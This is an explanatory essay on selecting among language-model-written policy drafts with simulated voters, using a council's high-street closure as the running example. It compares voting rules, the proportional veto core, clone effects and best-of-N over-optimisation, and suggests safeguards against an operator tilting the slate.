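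Simulated voters predict what people would like, and people may like a draft that promises something the council can't deliver. A draft offering free parking on land the council doesn't own could win easily. The council should remove factual errors and rule violations before the vote. It can write down the rules in advance, for example that emergency vehicles must have access and that every cost must match the budget. A model can then flag possible violations for a person to confirm.

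The rules should exclude drafts for their mistakes, not for the side they take. Freedman put a comparable restriction in her generation prompt, which banned slurs and calls to violence against real groups but allowed illiberal views, argued as their holders would have argued them. If the high-street screen removes five drafts against closure and none in favour, the council should find out whether the model makes more mistakes when it argues against closure. It can then correct the mistakes or sample new drafts with the same position, so that the screen doesn't leave that position underrepresented among the candidates.

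Next, the council looks for near-duplicates. It can use similarity scores to choose which drafts to compare, but the ballots are a better test because they show whether the voters treat the drafts as clones. This test can be too coarse if the voters, like Freedman's jurors, miss some differences between drafts. If five drafts propose closure from ten to four, the council can keep the clearest one and replace the other four with different proposals. The harm from leaving duplicates in depends partly on the voting rule.

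The final check looks for groups with nothing to vote for. A convenient measure for group g is

coverage of g = (1/|g|) × Σ over i in g of 1[max_j s_ij ≥ t_i]

where s_ij is voter i's score for draft j, t_i is the lowest score that voter would accept, and the bracket counts 1 if at least one draft reaches it. Take the scores of the three residents at the start and a pass mark of 6. The café owner accepts drafts 7 and 11, and the student accepts drafts 3 and 7. The wheelchair user accepts only draft 14, so removing that draft would leave this resident with none. All three have something to vote for, but no draft passes with all of them. That is a reason to ask the model for a new one, perhaps draft 7 with reserved parking bays.

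A fixed pass mark assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Asking whether each resident would prefer the draft to leaving the street as it is avoids that assumption, provided the slate also includes a draft for no change. If the same model writes the drafts and plays the voters, it can overlook a permit holder's main concern both times, and the simulated scores won't reveal the omission. Two or three real permit holders reading the slate would be more likely to notice it. The council should add any further drafts before the final ballots, and every voter should then rank the whole slate again.

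### The power to block a draft

For Chooi and colleagues, the sampling distribution does more than supply candidates. It also determines how much power each group of voters has. They define common ground with the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, which gives every group a right to block candidates in proportion to its size. A group T, out of n voters, can block candidate a if there is a set S of other candidates that every member prefers to a, and

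share of samples in S > 1 − |T|/n + ε

The slack ε makes blocking harder. When ε is zero, a group with 30 per cent of the voters must prefer more than 70 per cent of the samples to the one it wants to block.

Suppose some residents put every draft that closes the street at all hours below every other draft. They can block all of those drafts if their share of the voters is larger than the drafts' share of the samples. With 30 voters and 16 drafts, this gives:

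| All-hours drafts out of 16 | Share of the slate | Residents needed to block them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2 |
| 3 | 19% | 6 |
| 6 | 38% | 12 |
| 7 | 44% | 14 |
| 10 | 63% | 19 |

If 12 residents oppose closure at all hours, they can block it when the slate has six drafts proposing it but not when it has seven. A prompt that produces the seventh draft removes their veto, even though nobody has changed their mind.

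The winner can change for the same reason. One of the proofs by Chooi and colleagues uses two options and an electorate split evenly between them. If slightly more than half of the samples favour the first option, it wins because only its supporters can block the other. If the majority of samples shifts to the second option, that option wins instead. The proof uses this case to show that finding an acceptable candidate may take many samples. The case also shows that an operator could decide a close vote by editing the prompt to shift the majority of samples.

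A good reason to let the samples count in this way is that it can protect minorities. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, ignores the number of copies when voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, so the insult wins. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block the insult, because it makes up only 1 per cent of the samples. The weakness of this argument is its assumption that a rare statement is a fringe one. A proposal for more disabled parking may be rare only because the model tends to leave it out. If it appears in one draft out of 16, any two residents who rank it last can block it.

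Giving every possible text the same weight doesn't settle the dispute either. Chooi and colleagues imagine 100 voters choosing a number between 0 and 1, where 99 like only 0 and one likes only 1. Under a uniform distribution, the two numbers anyone wants have zero weight. One of their alternatives weights each candidate by its average benefit to the voters, so that a larger group is needed to block a more beneficial candidate. That requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which can't be read from rankings. Another, which they used in their experiments, is to pick a voter at random and write a candidate from that person's viewpoint. The choice of electorate then affects both the candidates and the votes. If a council gave permit holders nine of the 30 seats, they would have 30 per cent of the votes and, on average, 30 per cent of the drafts would be written from their viewpoint.

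A model's default distribution can also suit one population and fail another. Chooi and colleagues had a GPT model write a common-ground statement from the topic alone and measured its critical epsilon, the smallest slack at which no group can block it (lower is better). On abortion, the statement averaged 0.01 with a mixed electorate of simulated voters and 0.28 with a conservative one. A statement picked at random from the conservative voters' own slate averaged 0.18. Showing the model the profiles of 20 of the voters lowered its average to 0.11. The failure depended on the topic. On healthcare, the statement written from the topic alone averaged only 0.005 with conservatives. No real conservatives voted, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's ordinary answers are neutral.

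### Who could tilt the slate, and how to show it

The official who writes the prompt has the easiest opportunity to rig the slate. Asking for "proposals for a greener high street" would probably produce more closures than asking for "proposals for the high street", and neither prompt looks rigged. The official could also redraw the slate until a convenient one appeared. If the model writes an all-hours draft 37.5 per cent of the time, 39 per cent of slates will contain seven or more such drafts, so two or three attempts would usually be enough to take away the 12 residents' veto.

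Other people can influence the slate without changing the prompt. The model's supplier could change the mix of drafts through an update, even by accident. If the council writes one draft for each statement residents send in, a campaign could send dozens of similar statements to increase its share. Whoever screens the drafts or merges duplicates also changes the shares. For example, merging six all-hours drafts into one and leaving the other ten alone reduces the all-hours share from 38 to 9 per cent, and three residents could then block the remaining all-hours draft.

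Freedman lists the candidate set among the controls an operator can adjust openly, and warns that undisclosed design choices could make an unrepresentative result look democratically legitimate. To let others inspect this control, the council could publish the prompt, model version, temperature, number of samples and screening rules before it draws any samples. It should then accept the first slate those settings produce and archive every draft, including the ones it removes, because a company may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the run. A count of the drafts for each position, before and after screening, would show whether screening had changed the balance.

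The council can also report how much the result depends on the slate. In the example, it would state that the 12 opponents lose their veto once all-hours drafts reach 40 per cent of the samples. It could invite residents on each side to write their own version of the prompt and repeat the vote with each. If the same proposal wins every time, critics have less reason to object to the original prompt. If the winner changes, the council should publish the competing results and have councillors choose in public.

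## Turning the ballots into one winner

Suppose three drafts are left after screening. A closes the high street at all hours, B keeps it open with wider pavements, and C closes it from ten to four. The 30 simulated residents rank them like this:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A | C | B |
| 11 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

If the council wants the draft with the most first choices, it will publish A. Under other reasonable ways of counting the same ballots, B or C wins.

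### Five rules and three winners

Plurality counts only first choices. A wins with 13 votes, although the other 17 residents all rank it last.

Instant runoff eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, moves each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate, and repeats until one candidate remains. C is eliminated first, with six votes. All six of its supporters prefer B to A, so B wins by 17 to 13.

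The Borda count, which standard training approximates, gives a draft two points for each ballot that ranks it first and one point for each that ranks it second. C wins with 36 points, followed by B with 28 and A with 26.

Copeland's rule compares the drafts two at a time. A draft earns a point for each rival it beats and, in the version that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use, half a point for a tie. C beats A by 17 to 13 and B by 19 to 11, which gives it two points. B gets one for beating A, and A gets none. Social choice theorists call a candidate that beats every rival head to head a Condorcet winner.

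The Schulze method also elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it chooses C. It differs from Copeland's rule when majorities go in a circle. Suppose that 12 residents ranked the drafts A, B, C, eight ranked them B, C, A, and ten ranked them C, A, B. A would beat B by 14 votes, B would beat C by ten, and C would beat A by six. Under Copeland's rule all three tie with one win each. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, and the strength of a chain is its smallest margin. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of ten, while C's direct win over A has a strength of six, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 14, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of six, so A also ranks above B and wins. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of candidates. For 16 drafts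 that is about 4,000 steps, a tiny amount of work compared with writing the drafts.

Instant runoff elects B in the original example because it never counts the second choices of A's 13 supporters. Without A on the slate, C would have beaten B by 19 to 11. A is therefore a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner. If the model had not written A, its 13 supporters would have got C instead of B, the draft they like least.

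### Adding, multiplying and taking the lowest score

Rankings do not record how strongly a resident prefers one draft to another. If the simulated voters give scores, the council can compare the drafts by their total score, their lowest score or the product of all their scores. With s_ij for voter i's score for draft j, these are

sum: Σᵢ s_ij  minimum: minᵢ s_ij  product: Πᵢ s_ij

Here are some invented scores that fit the rankings above. The last row gives the 30th root of the product, which ranks the drafts the same way as the product and is easier to read.

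| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 13 residents | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Each of the 11 residents | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Each of the 6 residents | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum | 164 | 109 | 143 |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Product (30th root) | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

A wins under the sum because its supporters like it much more than anyone likes the other drafts. C, which nobody scores below 4, wins under the minimum and the product. But the minimum can depend on a single ballot. If one of the 11 residents gave C a 1, A would have the highest minimum, while C would still have the highest product. A score of 0 would make C's product zero, so under the product any one voter can rule out a draft by scoring it 0.

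Each method rests on a different assumption about how to compare residents' scores. Suppose A's 13 supporters had used the scale more cautiously and halved all their scores. C would win on the sum by 117 to 99, although nobody's ranking had changed. The product would still elect C, because halving those scores divides every draft's product by the same number. If instead the other 17 residents had scored more generously, adding 5 to every score, the sum would still elect A, since each draft would gain 85 points, but the product and the minimum would switch from C to A.

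The sum therefore makes sense only if one point means the same amount of benefit to everyone. The product needs a zero with a definite meaning for each resident, such as "no better than leaving the street as it is". The minimum needs levels to be comparable across residents, so that one who gives a 4 is better off than one who gives a 2.

Scores from personalised reward models satisfy none of these conditions. The choices used to fit them determine only the differences between scores, so the zero is arbitrary, and the size of those differences depends partly on how consistently a person answered. Predicted probabilities are easier to justify. If each simulated voter estimates the chance that its resident would accept a draft, the sum is the expected number of residents who would accept it, and the council doesn't have to compare strengths of feeling. The estimates must be calibrated, meaning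 that people accept about 70 per cent of the drafts given a 70 per cent chance.

The council could also rescale each resident's scores so that the favourite gets 1 and the least favourite gets 0. C would then win with the highest total, 18.6, ahead of B with 15.5 and A with 13. This stops anyone from gaining influence by using more of the scale, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. A wheelchair user who would lose access to the shops would count no more than someone with a mild preference for wider pavements.

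### What a ranking can cost

Using only rankings avoids these comparisons, but it can elect a draft that does much less good overall. Suppose 51 per cent of residents gain 0.01 from draft A and nothing from draft B, while the other 49 per cent gain 1 from B and nothing from A. A wins any majority vote, but B's average benefit is about 96 times as large.

Researchers measure this loss by distortion, which here means the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total benefit to the winner's. The bounds on the size of the electorate used the same idea with distances in place of benefits.

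*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) summarises early results on distortion, which seemed to favour plurality, the rule that uses the least information. When voters rank without error and each voter's benefits add up to the same total, plurality's distortion grows with the square of the number of candidates. This is the best growth rate possible for a rule that doesn't use chance. Under the same assumptions, the distortion of the Borda count and Copeland's rule has no upper limit.

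Alipour and Goyal show that the comparison changes when voters make mistakes. They suppose that benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model with every benefit multiplied by β, so that a higher β means fewer mistakes. In a very large electorate, the distortion of both the Borda count and Copeland's rule is then at most

β × (1 + e^{−β}) / (1 − e^{−β})

for any number of candidates. At β = 5, a voter facing the best and worst possible options picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the bound is about 5.1. With 16 candidates, plurality's distortion can reach about 7. At β = 10 the bound for the other two rules rises to 10, so for a slate of this size the results no longer show that they are safer than plurality.

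Mistakes help because people make more of them when they care less, so the vote reflects the strength of their preferences even though each ballot contains only an order. In the example with A and B, if β = 5, the 51 per cent who barely prefer A would rank it first only slightly more than half the time, while B's supporters would almost always rank B first. B would therefore get about 73 per cent of the votes.

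This advantage disappears if simulated voters rank drafts strictly by score, as Freedman's do. A simulated resident whose score for A is only 0.01 higher then votes for A every time. The council could restore the noise by drawing each ballot at random from the probabilities the reward model predicts. That would help only if the fitted scores reflect how much residents care, and with only 30 voters, it would make the result depend partly on chance.

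A rule that uses chance can have lower distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study maximal lotteries, which choose the winner at random with probabilities set so that no rival would beat the chosen candidate on average. The worst-case distortion is half the bound above, or about 2.5 at β = 5. They show that for large β the Borda count, and therefore an idealised version of standard training, can have about twice the distortion of the lottery. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the circular example, it would return A in a third of runs, B in a fifth and C in the rest. The same ballots can therefore produce different answers, which is awkward for a council that wants residents to be able to check the result. Publishing the random draw would at least let others repeat the count.

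*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) considers voters whose benefit from a candidate is a weighted sum of that candidate's features, as in Freedman's reward models. Adding duplicate candidates has little effect on distortion measured this way, whereas many older bounds get worse with every extra candidate. This matters because language models can easily fill a slate with near-copies.

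### What copies do to the count

Suppose the model also wrote A′, a clone of A, and six of A's 13 supporters rank it first. A now has seven first choices, A′ has six, B has 11 and C has six. Plurality elects B, because A's supporters have split their vote.

Under the Borda count, a clone can help the original. If B′, a copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, replaces A′, B now wins with 58 points to C's 55. With four drafts, first place is worth three points. B gains 30 points from the new draft, one from each resident, while C gains only 19 because the 11 residents who put B first also rank B′ above C. A council that wanted to keep the street open could win this vote by asking the model for a slightly worse version of B.

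*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) notes that neither plurality nor the Borda count is independent of clones. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes the winner, except that another clone from the same set may take its place. Instant runoff and the Schulze method both have this property. With either A′ or B′ on the slate, instant runoff still elects B and the Schulze method still elects C. Copeland's rule also elects C in both cases, since C still beats every rival, but it is not independent of clones in general. In the circular example, adding a copy of A that everyone ranks just below A breaks the three-way tie, because A and C then have two wins each and B has only one.

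Two drafts from a language model will rarely be exact clones, meaning that all 30 ballots rank them next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two candidates come to being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other and by the average number of candidates ranked between them. Averaged over all pairs in a slate of 16, these measures are 87.5 per cent and 4.7, whatever the ballots look like. Two drafts separated on only 10 per cent of ballots would therefore be unusually alike, and the council could use this to find near-duplicates.

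Delemazure proves that, with four or more candidates, neither instant runoff nor the Schulze method is reliably immune to approximate clones, however close the copies are. Under instant runoff, a single ballot that separates the clones can change the winner. In one example, 13 residents rank the drafts A, C, B, nine rank them B, C, A, and eight rank them C, B, A. Instant runoff eliminates C and elects B by 17 to 13. Suppose a fourth draft, B′, is added and is next to B on every ballot except one. Of B's nine supporters, five put B′ first, three put it just below B, and one puts it below C. B now has only four first choices and is eliminated. Three of its ballots move to B′ and the fourth moves to C, so C leads B′ by nine to eight. B′ is eliminated next, and C beats A.

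Removing a near-copy changes the winner less often in practice than the proof might suggest. Delemazure examined ballots from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating competitions. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner, especially under rules immune to exact clones. These rules offer some protection against near-copies, but the council should still rerun the count without each suspected copy.

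### Letting groups strike drafts out

In the original example, C beats both rivals by a majority and nobody ranks it last. Often no candidate meets both conditions. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example with 100 people and three options, where 60 people rank the options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. Plurality, instant runoff, Copeland's rule and the Schulze method all elect a, the last choice of 40 people. The Borda count elects b, which nobody ranks last, by 140 points to 120.

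They argue that the better choice depends on what the people are deciding. In a presidential election, a is better because a president opposed by 60 per cent of the public would struggle to govern. If the options are meeting times, everyone can presumably come at time b, whereas many would miss a meeting at time a. If the options are terms for ending an armed conflict, a is unlikely to stop the violence. A council position on the high street is somewhere between these cases, because the council needs enough support to carry out the plan, but residents will also have to live with the result every day.

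The proportional veto core can protect the minority in such cases. For a fixed slate of N drafts and V voters, a group of t voters can strike out

v(t) = ⌈N × t / V⌉ − 1

drafts, where the brackets mean rounding up. The group blocks a draft if all its members prefer the same N − v(t) other drafts to it. The core consists of the drafts that no group blocks.

With three drafts and 30 residents, a group of 11 to 20 can strike out one draft, and a larger group can strike out two. The 17 residents who rank A last therefore block A, and the 13 who rank B last block B. A group of 11 to 20 could block C only if all its members ranked C last, and no resident does. A larger group could block C only if all its members preferred the same other draft to C, but only 13 residents prefer A to C and only 11 prefer B to C. C is therefore the only draft in the core.

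Critical epsilon measures how far a draft is from the core. For a draft a it is

ε(a) = max over T and S of |S|/N + |T|/V − 1

or zero if that number is negative. T is a group of voters, and S is a set of drafts that all of them prefer to a. For A, the worst case is the 17 residents who prefer both other drafts, which gives 2/3 + 17/30 − 1, or 0.23. For B it is 2/3 + 13/30 − 1, or 0.10, and for C it is zero. By this measure, B, the instant-runoff winner, is a better compromise than A, the plurality winner.

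Thirty voters can form more than a billion different groups, but a program doesn't need to check them all. Ianovski and Kondratev turn the problem into finding the maximum flow through a network, which a computer can do quickly. Chooi and colleagues extend their method to calculate critical epsilon.

Moulin proved that the core of a fixed slate always contains at least one candidate, and it often contains many. According to Ianovski and Kondratev, if a large electorate ranked a few candidates at random, about half the candidates would be in the core on average. Real ballots have more structure than random rankings, but the council still needs a way to pick one draft. Chooi and colleagues suggest taking the draft in the core with the highest Borda score.

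Ianovski and Kondratev propose another method, called veto by consumption. All the voters "eat" their lowest-ranked remaining draft at the same speed, and move on to their next-lowest when it is gone. In the example, 17 residents start on A and 13 on B. When the 17 finish A, about three quarters of B is gone. Six of them then move to B and the other 11 to C. B is gone before the 11 have eaten much of C, so C wins.

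Chooi and colleagues prove their main guarantee for a simpler procedure. It draws a voter at random, strikes out that voter's least favourite draft, and repeats until one draft is left. With three drafts, it uses only two residents' ballots and elects C about 60 per cent of the time. The guarantee requires far more samples than this example has.

The veto core also depends on rankings that reflect voters' real preferences. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, give an example with four candidates and three voters, who approve b and c, b and d, and c and d. Nobody approves a. If someone turns these approvals into rankings with a in third place on every ballot, the voters veto their last choices, d, c and b, and only a is left in the core. The same thing could happen if simulated residents can say only which drafts are acceptable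 and the council breaks ties arbitrarily to get full rankings.

For such ballots, Halpern and colleagues consider groups in which every member approves at least a share s of the candidates. They ask how large such a group must be to guarantee that at least one member approves the winner. If the candidate with the most approvals wins, the group must contain more than 1/(1 + s) of the voters. The best possible rule lowers this threshold to 1 − s. If the group's members each approve half the drafts, they must make up more than two thirds of the electorate under the first rule, but only more than half under the best one.

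### Whether copies should have weight

Freedman uses instant runoff as her main rule because clusters of similar responses could split the votes of like-minded jurors. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* gives the same reason for using the Schulze method in the Habermas Machine, which applies it twice. Simulated voters first rank 16 sampled statements, and only the Schulze winner goes forward. Participants then rank four such winners themselves, and the method selects one.

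The veto core is not immune to clones. If the high-street slate contains three copies of A instead of one, the 13 residents who like A prefer three of the five drafts to C, which is enough to block C. The opponents of A can no longer block its best copy, because they prefer only two drafts to it. That copy is now the only draft in the core, although nobody's opinion has changed. From Freedman's point of view, a voting rule should prevent this.

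Chooi and colleagues reply that the number of copies can be useful information. In their example of 99 neutral statements and one insult, a clone-proof rule lets the insult win. Under the veto core, two objectors among 100 voters are enough to block the insult. The Borda count may also block it. If 51 voters rank the insult first, the other 49 rank it last, and all rank the neutral statements in the same order, the top neutral statement wins by 9,849 points to 5,049.

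Removing duplicates before applying the veto rule doesn't give the council the benefits of both approaches. If the council merges the 99 neutral statements into one, only two candidates remain, and the core is whichever one the majority prefers, which is again the insult.

If the model writes each draft for a resident drawn at random, three copies of A are some evidence of how many residents want A. But if all the drafts come from one general prompt, the copies mostly reflect what the model tends to write, and there is little reason to let them remove C from the core. In that case a clone-proof rule seems safer, as long as the council has already screened out insults and other unacceptable drafts.

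### How the rules performed on simulated ballots

Chooi and colleagues compared these rules on six political topics, using veto by consumption as the veto rule and GPT-5 mini to play the voters. For each topic they collected ten sets of ballots, each with 100 personas ranking 100 persona-written statements. From each set they drew 20 voters and 20 statements at random, four times, and applied each rule only to those voters' rankings of those statements. This produced 40 small elections per topic. They calculated the winner's critical epsilon using all 100 voters and all 100 statements, so the results show whether a rule's choice from a small sample was also acceptable to the larger group.

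| Mean critical epsilon | Veto by consumption | Borda | Schulze | Instant runoff | Plurality | Random statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0203 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 |
| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0233 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 |
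| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0086 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 |

The five rules finished in the same order on all six topics. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random on every topic, and instant runoff did worse than random on two. A statement can win under plurality because a small group ranks it first, even if many other voters rank it near the bottom, and critical epsilon penalises statements like this.

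The differences between the best three rules are small in absolute terms. With 100 voters and 100 statements, critical epsilon changes in steps of 0.01, or one voter or statement. On abortion, the Schulze winner was about one step from the core on average, while the veto rule's average was equivalent to a single step in about three of the 40 elections. The veto rule was designed to choose from the core, so its good score on this measure is expected. The Borda count's result is more useful because it came close to the veto rule using only simple arithmetic, and Chooi and colleagues call it a possible compromise for practical use.

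They also ran the rules on real preference data from PrefLib, an online library, this time giving each rule all the ballots. Among the standard rules, the Borda count again had the lowest critical epsilon and plurality the highest, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from how GPT-5 mini plays voters. Both tests judged the rules by critical epsilon, and neither measured whether people would accept the winning statement. A council that cares more about majority support than minority objections would want a different measure.

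Freedman's experiment shows how often the choice of rule changes the answer. In each of her 200 draws per jury, she applied plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and Copeland's rule to the same 30 ballots. The most frequent winner was the same under all four rules in seven of the nine cases with a jury from a single century, but in only one of the three with a mixed jury. The winners in the other four cases were as follows, with the share of draws each one won in brackets.

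| Question and jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, 21st century | 9 (89%) | 9 (64%) | 9 (51%) | 1 (94%) |
| Witchcraft, 21st century | 9 (97%) | 9 (81%) | 4 (59%) | 4 (98%) |
| Gender equality, mixed | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage, mixed | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (80%) | 6 (70%) |

Freedman suggests that the rule may matter more when jurors come from different cohorts. Her results support this only weakly, because they include just three mixed cases, and the 20th-century juries are evidence against it. Their members' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.08 or 0.09, almost as low as in the mixed juries, but all four rules picked the same winner on every question. The rules picked different winners in two single-century cases, both with 21st-century juries, whose members agreed with one another much more. How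 much jurors disagree overall therefore doesn't seem to determine whether the rule matters. That may depend more on whether the slate contains a broadly acceptable second choice, like C on the high street.

Plurality and instant runoff had the same most frequent winner in all 12 cases, so the clone protection that led Freedman to choose instant runoff made no visible difference to her main results. Near-identical responses were unlikely in her slates because she had asked for ten deliberately varied responses to each question. Testing whether the protection matters in practice would require running the same juries on responses sampled repeatedly from one ordinary prompt.

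## How the quality of the winner changes with the number of candidates

The examples so far have used 16 drafts. A larger slate gives the voters more good drafts to find but also more drafts to misjudge. Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the simulated voters are, especially about the drafts they like best.

### When the voters judge correctly

Suppose first that the electorate's combined score ranks the drafts in exactly the order of their true quality, meaning their average benefit to the real residents. If the model then writes one more draft, the winner of the original N beats it with probability N/(N + 1), because all N + 1 drafts come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the best. A seventeenth draft, for example, has about a 6 per cent chance of beating the first 16.

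This holds for any distribution of quality without ties. How much better the winner is depends on the distribution. If quality follows a normal curve, the expected results are:

| Drafts | Chance of beating a fresh draft | Winner's quality, in standard deviations above the average draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

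The first 16 drafts bring a gain of 1.77 standard deviations in quality, and the next 84 add only 0.74. The size of a standard deviation depends on the model and the prompt. If the drafts are nearly equal in quality, selection gains little no matter how many there are. A prompt that doubled the spread in quality without lowering the average would double the gain from 16 drafts. Reaching the same gain by sampling more would take about 3,000 drafts.

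### When the score is roughly right

Now let the electorate's score have a correlation of ρ with true quality, and suppose the two are jointly normal. For a draft whose score is s standard deviations above average, the expected true quality is then ρ × s standard deviations above average. The winner's expected quality is therefore

ρ × (expected highest score among N drafts)

With ρ = 0.5, the winner of 16 drafts is 0.88 standard deviations above average, barely better than the best of three drafts under a perfect score. It beats a fresh draft about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent if the score were perfect.

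Adding voters raises ρ, the correlation between a draft's average score and its true quality, by less when the voters' errors are correlated. Suppose the standard deviation of each simulated voter's errors is twice that of the drafts' true quality. With 30 voters, ρ is 0.94 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 30 voters are equivalent to 4.4 independent ones, and ρ is 0.72. Increasing the number of voters to 300 then raises ρ only to 0.74, and the expected quality of the winner of 16 drafts rises from 1.28 to 1.31 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping 30 voters and sampling two more drafts would raise the winner's expected quality slightly more.

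Lee and colleagues found a similar plateau when they predicted survey answers with 30, 50 and 100 personas per demographic group, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy largely stopped improving at about 30 personas. They measured how well the personas reproduced a distribution of answers, so we can't infer from their result how the quality of a winning text would change.

In the joint normal model, a score that predicts quality poorly makes extra drafts less useful but never makes a larger slate harmful, because ρ stays the same however high the scores go. This may not hold for real scores, since the highest-scoring drafts can be the ones the voters misjudged.

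### When the highest scores are wrong

Suppose that one draft in 50 promises a free shuttle bus that nobody has budgeted for, and that the council's screening misses the problem. Every simulated resident ranks such a draft first, but real residents would rate it three standard deviations below average once they learned that the bus had no funding. For all other drafts, the simulated score is perfectly accurate.

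| Drafts | Chance of a false promise on the slate | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.78 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.45 |
| 32 | 48% | −0.34 |
| 100 | 87% | −2.27 |

Quality peaks at about six drafts and then falls, because a larger set is more likely to include a draft with a false promise. The winner's simulated score would keep rising with each row of the table. This is over-optimisation, and it can happen even when the score is accurate for 98 per cent of drafts.

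Sampling more candidates can raise the winner's score while making the winner worse. Researchers have studied this effect since at least 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 answers from each of three language models to each of 1,319 school maths problems, and used a small open reward model to pick the best of N. As N grew, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, but the share that were correct rose to a peak and then fell. The fall was easy to see because a program can check maths answers. For a question about a high street, which has no such check, only the rising score would be visible.

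Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how large the loss can be. They measure the score's error, e, as the root-mean-square difference between score and true quality over the answers the model normally writes. They also use a coverage number, C, for how rarely the model writes answers as good as the ones it is competing with. If the target is a typical draft from the best 5 per cent of the model's output, C is 20. With quality on a scale from 0 to R, and once N is large enough relative to C, the winner falls short of the target by at most a constant multiple of

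R × C × ln(R/e) / N + √N × e

The term divided by N is the risk that the slate contains no draft good enough, which shrinks as the slate grows. The term with √N is the loss caused by the score's errors. A draft can win only if the model writes it, and any given draft is at most N times as likely to appear in N attempts as in one. The score's average squared error on the winner is therefore at most N times that on an ordinary draft, so its typical error is at most √N times as large.

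The formula omits its constants, so the council cannot use it to calculate the best N. But it gives the shape of the curve, and Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses about √N × e. Even with the best N, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only with e to the power of two thirds, while the theoretical limit for any method shrinks with e itself. If e is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, these are 0.046 and 0.01, before the constants. Best-of-N can match the better rate under the stronger condition that the model rarely underproduces any answer the target would give, not only the average one.

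### Remedies for a single score

Best-of-N uses one number for two jobs. A larger N finds better drafts, but it also makes the selection trust the score more. Huang and colleagues separate these jobs in a method they call inference-time pessimism. It chooses at random among the better drafts, giving each a weight

w = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is a threshold that makes the average weight equal to 1. Suppose a model writes four drafts equally often and they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.65 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, so the method returns the top draft 62.5 per cent of the time and the second the rest of the time. With β = 0.5 all four drafts have some chance, and the top one's falls to 37.5 per cent.

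The program estimates λ from one batch of samples. It then goes through a second batch, accepting each draft with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. The weights have a ceiling that does not depend on N, which limits the advantage of a rare draft with an inflated score. Huang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best possible rate when β is well chosen, and that increasing N never lowers its quality below a guaranteed level. In their tests on school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy eventually fell as N grew, while their method's stayed nearly constant.

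Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute part of this conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block also worked on the earlier paper. They argue that mean squared error is an odd way to judge a score used only to rank answers, because multiplying every score by ten changes the error greatly but leaves the winner the same. They instead judge the score by how often it misranks two ordinary answers, and a method by how often its answer beats an ordinary one. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also note that in the earlier experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly either beat the more complicated method or matched it with fewer samples.

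This standard seems closer to what the council needs, since its ballots are rankings. But a slightly inferior winner and a disastrous one count as the same loss. The false shuttle bus is one lost comparison, however angry the residents are. If the council cares about rare disasters, the measure used by Huang and colleagues is better.

The two papers agree that over-optimisation happens when N is too large. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss also includes a term that grows with N, roughly N times the rate of disagreement. Their remedy ranks all the drafts by score and returns one at random from the top 1/M. With 160 drafts and M = 16, it picks from the top ten. No draft is more than about M times as likely to be returned as the model was to generate it, so the loss from wrong scores stops growing with N.

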